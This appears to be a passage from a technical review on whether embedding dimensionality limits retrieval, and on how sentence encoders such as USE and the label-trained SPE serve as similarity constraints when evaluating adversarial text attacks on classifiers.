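Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, cite older results showing that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents if the margin can be arbitrarily small. For pairs (k = 2), that is five dimensions. However, for 100 documents the known construction guarantees a margin of less than a billionth, which would be lost to rounding errors. They also prove that the number of dimensions needed for the largest possible margin, about 1/(2√k), grows only in proportion to k log(n/k) for n documents, so going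 from a million documents to a billion adds relatively few. In addition, they found that training with a different loss function produced working vectors in far fewer dimensions than the contrastive loss of Weller and colleagues, so the figure of 18 partly reflects the training method.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors of existing encoders fixed and calculated the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these ideal queries found at least 95% of the right documents. Trained encoders rarely found more than half. After fine-tuning on part of LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered every training query correctly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new queries, although all of those documents were in its training data. Wikum and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers that also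 conclude that geometry is not the main difficulty in LIMIT.

Even random document vectors would allow the 95% result. Among 50,000 random directions in 2,560 dimensions, the sum of any two has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of them and at most about 0.1 with any other. The result therefore shows that suitable query vectors exist, but not that the document vectors are organized by meaning. This supports Wikum and colleagues' conclusion that the hard part is learning to map a text to the right vector.

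A single vector of practical size cannot represent every pattern of matches between queries and documents. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) construct queries and documents for which single vectors must be exponentially large, while a moderate number of vectors per text is enough. On a benchmark based on this construction, single-vector encoders did poorly and barely improved with fine-tuning, whereas encoders with several vectors per text improved substantially.

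Retrieval limits have little direct bearing on a similarity constraint, which compares two texts and doesn't return a set. If only sameness of meaning matters, sentences fall into separate groups of paraphrases, and the number of sets is the number of groups, not C(n, k). The volume argument then gives a minimum of only nine dimensions to separate a billion meanings with a margin of 0.1. If each sentence also belonged to a different group under each of 100 conditions, there would be 100 times as many sets, but the minimum would rise only to 11. More dimensions may be needed in practice, but these minimums are so far below the size of real embeddings that having too few dimensions is an unlikely reason for a constraint to accept an added "not".

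*Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) proves a limit on how well low-dimensional embeddings can satisfy statements of the form "i is closer to j than to k", the same form as the triplet tests of paraphrases and negations. For any D of at least 240, some collections of these statements can all be satisfied in D dimensions, but no embedding whose dimension is below a certain fraction of D satisfies many more than half of them. Placing the items at random on a line already satisfies half. Ranking vectors of length 1 by distance is the same as ranking them by cosine, so the limit applies to cosine too.

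But the proof uses random statements, and judgments of meaning are far from random. For example, if i is closer to j than to k, a paraphrase of i is usually closer to j as well. Arvanitakis and colleagues also cite experiments in which randomly removing half of an encoder's dimensions lowered its performance by less than 10%, which suggests that current encoders have more dimensions than they need.

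Extra dimensions would not help with the three sentences about pasta and hotel beds, because no space can place A both closer to B than to C and closer to C than to B. *Embedding Subspace Partitioning for Dynamic Multi-Objective Retrieval* (2026) shows that the number of dimensions one encoder needs to serve several search objectives grows with the conflict between them. But this result requires a single table of scores to approximate the ideal scores for every objective. The ideal scores of B and C as neighbours of A are (1, 0) for topic and (0, 1) for sentiment. The best compromise, (0.5, 0.5), differs from each ideal pair by 71% of that pair's length, however many dimensions there are.

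### Learning the space from labels

Henderson and colleagues propose learning an embedding space for the problem at hand, which avoids the conflict by giving up the other tasks. The Semantics-Preserving-Encoder (SPE) of Herel and colleagues is a partial step in this direction. They argue that labels such as "positive" and "negative" separate opposites that general encoders place close together.

SPE averages the vectors of seven classifiers built with fastText, a program that averages one short vector per word and predicts a label from the result. The sentence vectors typically have about ten numbers, and their cosine threshold is 0.95. Herel and colleagues trained more than 40 classifiers and looked for the combination that best matched human judgments on 400 pairs of original and attacked sentences collected by Morris and colleagues. They trained the chosen seven on two inference datasets,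 sentences labelled as grammatical or not, film reviews, Yelp reviews, texts labelled by emotion, and questions from the programming site Stack Overflow.

Adding further classifiers made the match worse. One of the harmful ones had been trained to tell formal English from slang, a task for which "good" and "bad" are interchangeable. In terms of the model with topic and sentiment, it reduced the weight of sentiment. The same classifier might well have been the most useful one for an attack on a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, so the best seven classifiers depend on the task.

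SPE raised TextFooler's success rate after human checking, and it also made the much stricter TFAdjusted usable. TFAdjusted succeeded on at most 2.6% of texts in any of the four datasets with USE, compared with 8% to 13% with SPE. People accepted most of the SPE results, which left success rates of 4.5% to 11.8% after human checking.

The design has weaknesses that these tests did not measure. Because fastText averages word vectors, SPE gives "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" identical embeddings, unless the classifiers also used word pairs. That doesn't matter much for sentiment, but it would make SPE unusable for a task that depends on who did what. Averaging the seven classifiers' vectors is also questionable, because separately trained classifiers do not share a coordinate system. If one represents praise as (1, 0) and another as (−1, 0), the two cancel out.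 Joining the vectors end to end would avoid this, and the embedding would have only about 70 numbers.

The main objection to an embedding space trained on the task's labels is that it may share the target model's errors. For example, a target model may associate Spielberg's name with a positive review because most training reviews that mention him are favourable. If an attack replaces his name with another director's, the model may wrongly change its answer. An encoder trained on the same labels may have learned the same association. It would then place the original and altered reviews far apart, and the similarity constraint would reject a valid attack.

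This makes the target model look better than it is, while a general encoder's usual errors make the model look worse. In the extreme case, if the encoder is the target model itself and the same distance measures inputs and outputs, the adversarial gain is 1 for every altered text that changes the output, no matter how badly the model fails.

Herel and colleagues tested SPE on Yelp and film reviews. The concern applies to these reviews because two of SPE's classifiers were trained on data from the same sources.

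Their results nevertheless suggest that SPE did not hide many of the target model's mistakes. If it had, the search would have found fewer attacks that people accepted, but it found more than with USE. The improvement was largest on Yelp, where the labels overlapped directly. The search also found more on the offensive and hateful tweets, although none of the seven classifiers had been trained on labels for offence or hate, so the improvement did not require shared labels.

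People rated only the texts that SPE accepted, so their ratings do not show whether it wrongly rejected others. Having people judge a sample of the texts that fooled the target model but failed the similarity check could test this. The risk should also be smaller if the encoder is trained on different examples from the target model. A conditional encoder needs no labels from the task at all, only a description of it. But the best conditional encoders so far were trained on image captions, with conditions that mostly concern things visible in a picture rather than something like a reviewer's opinion.
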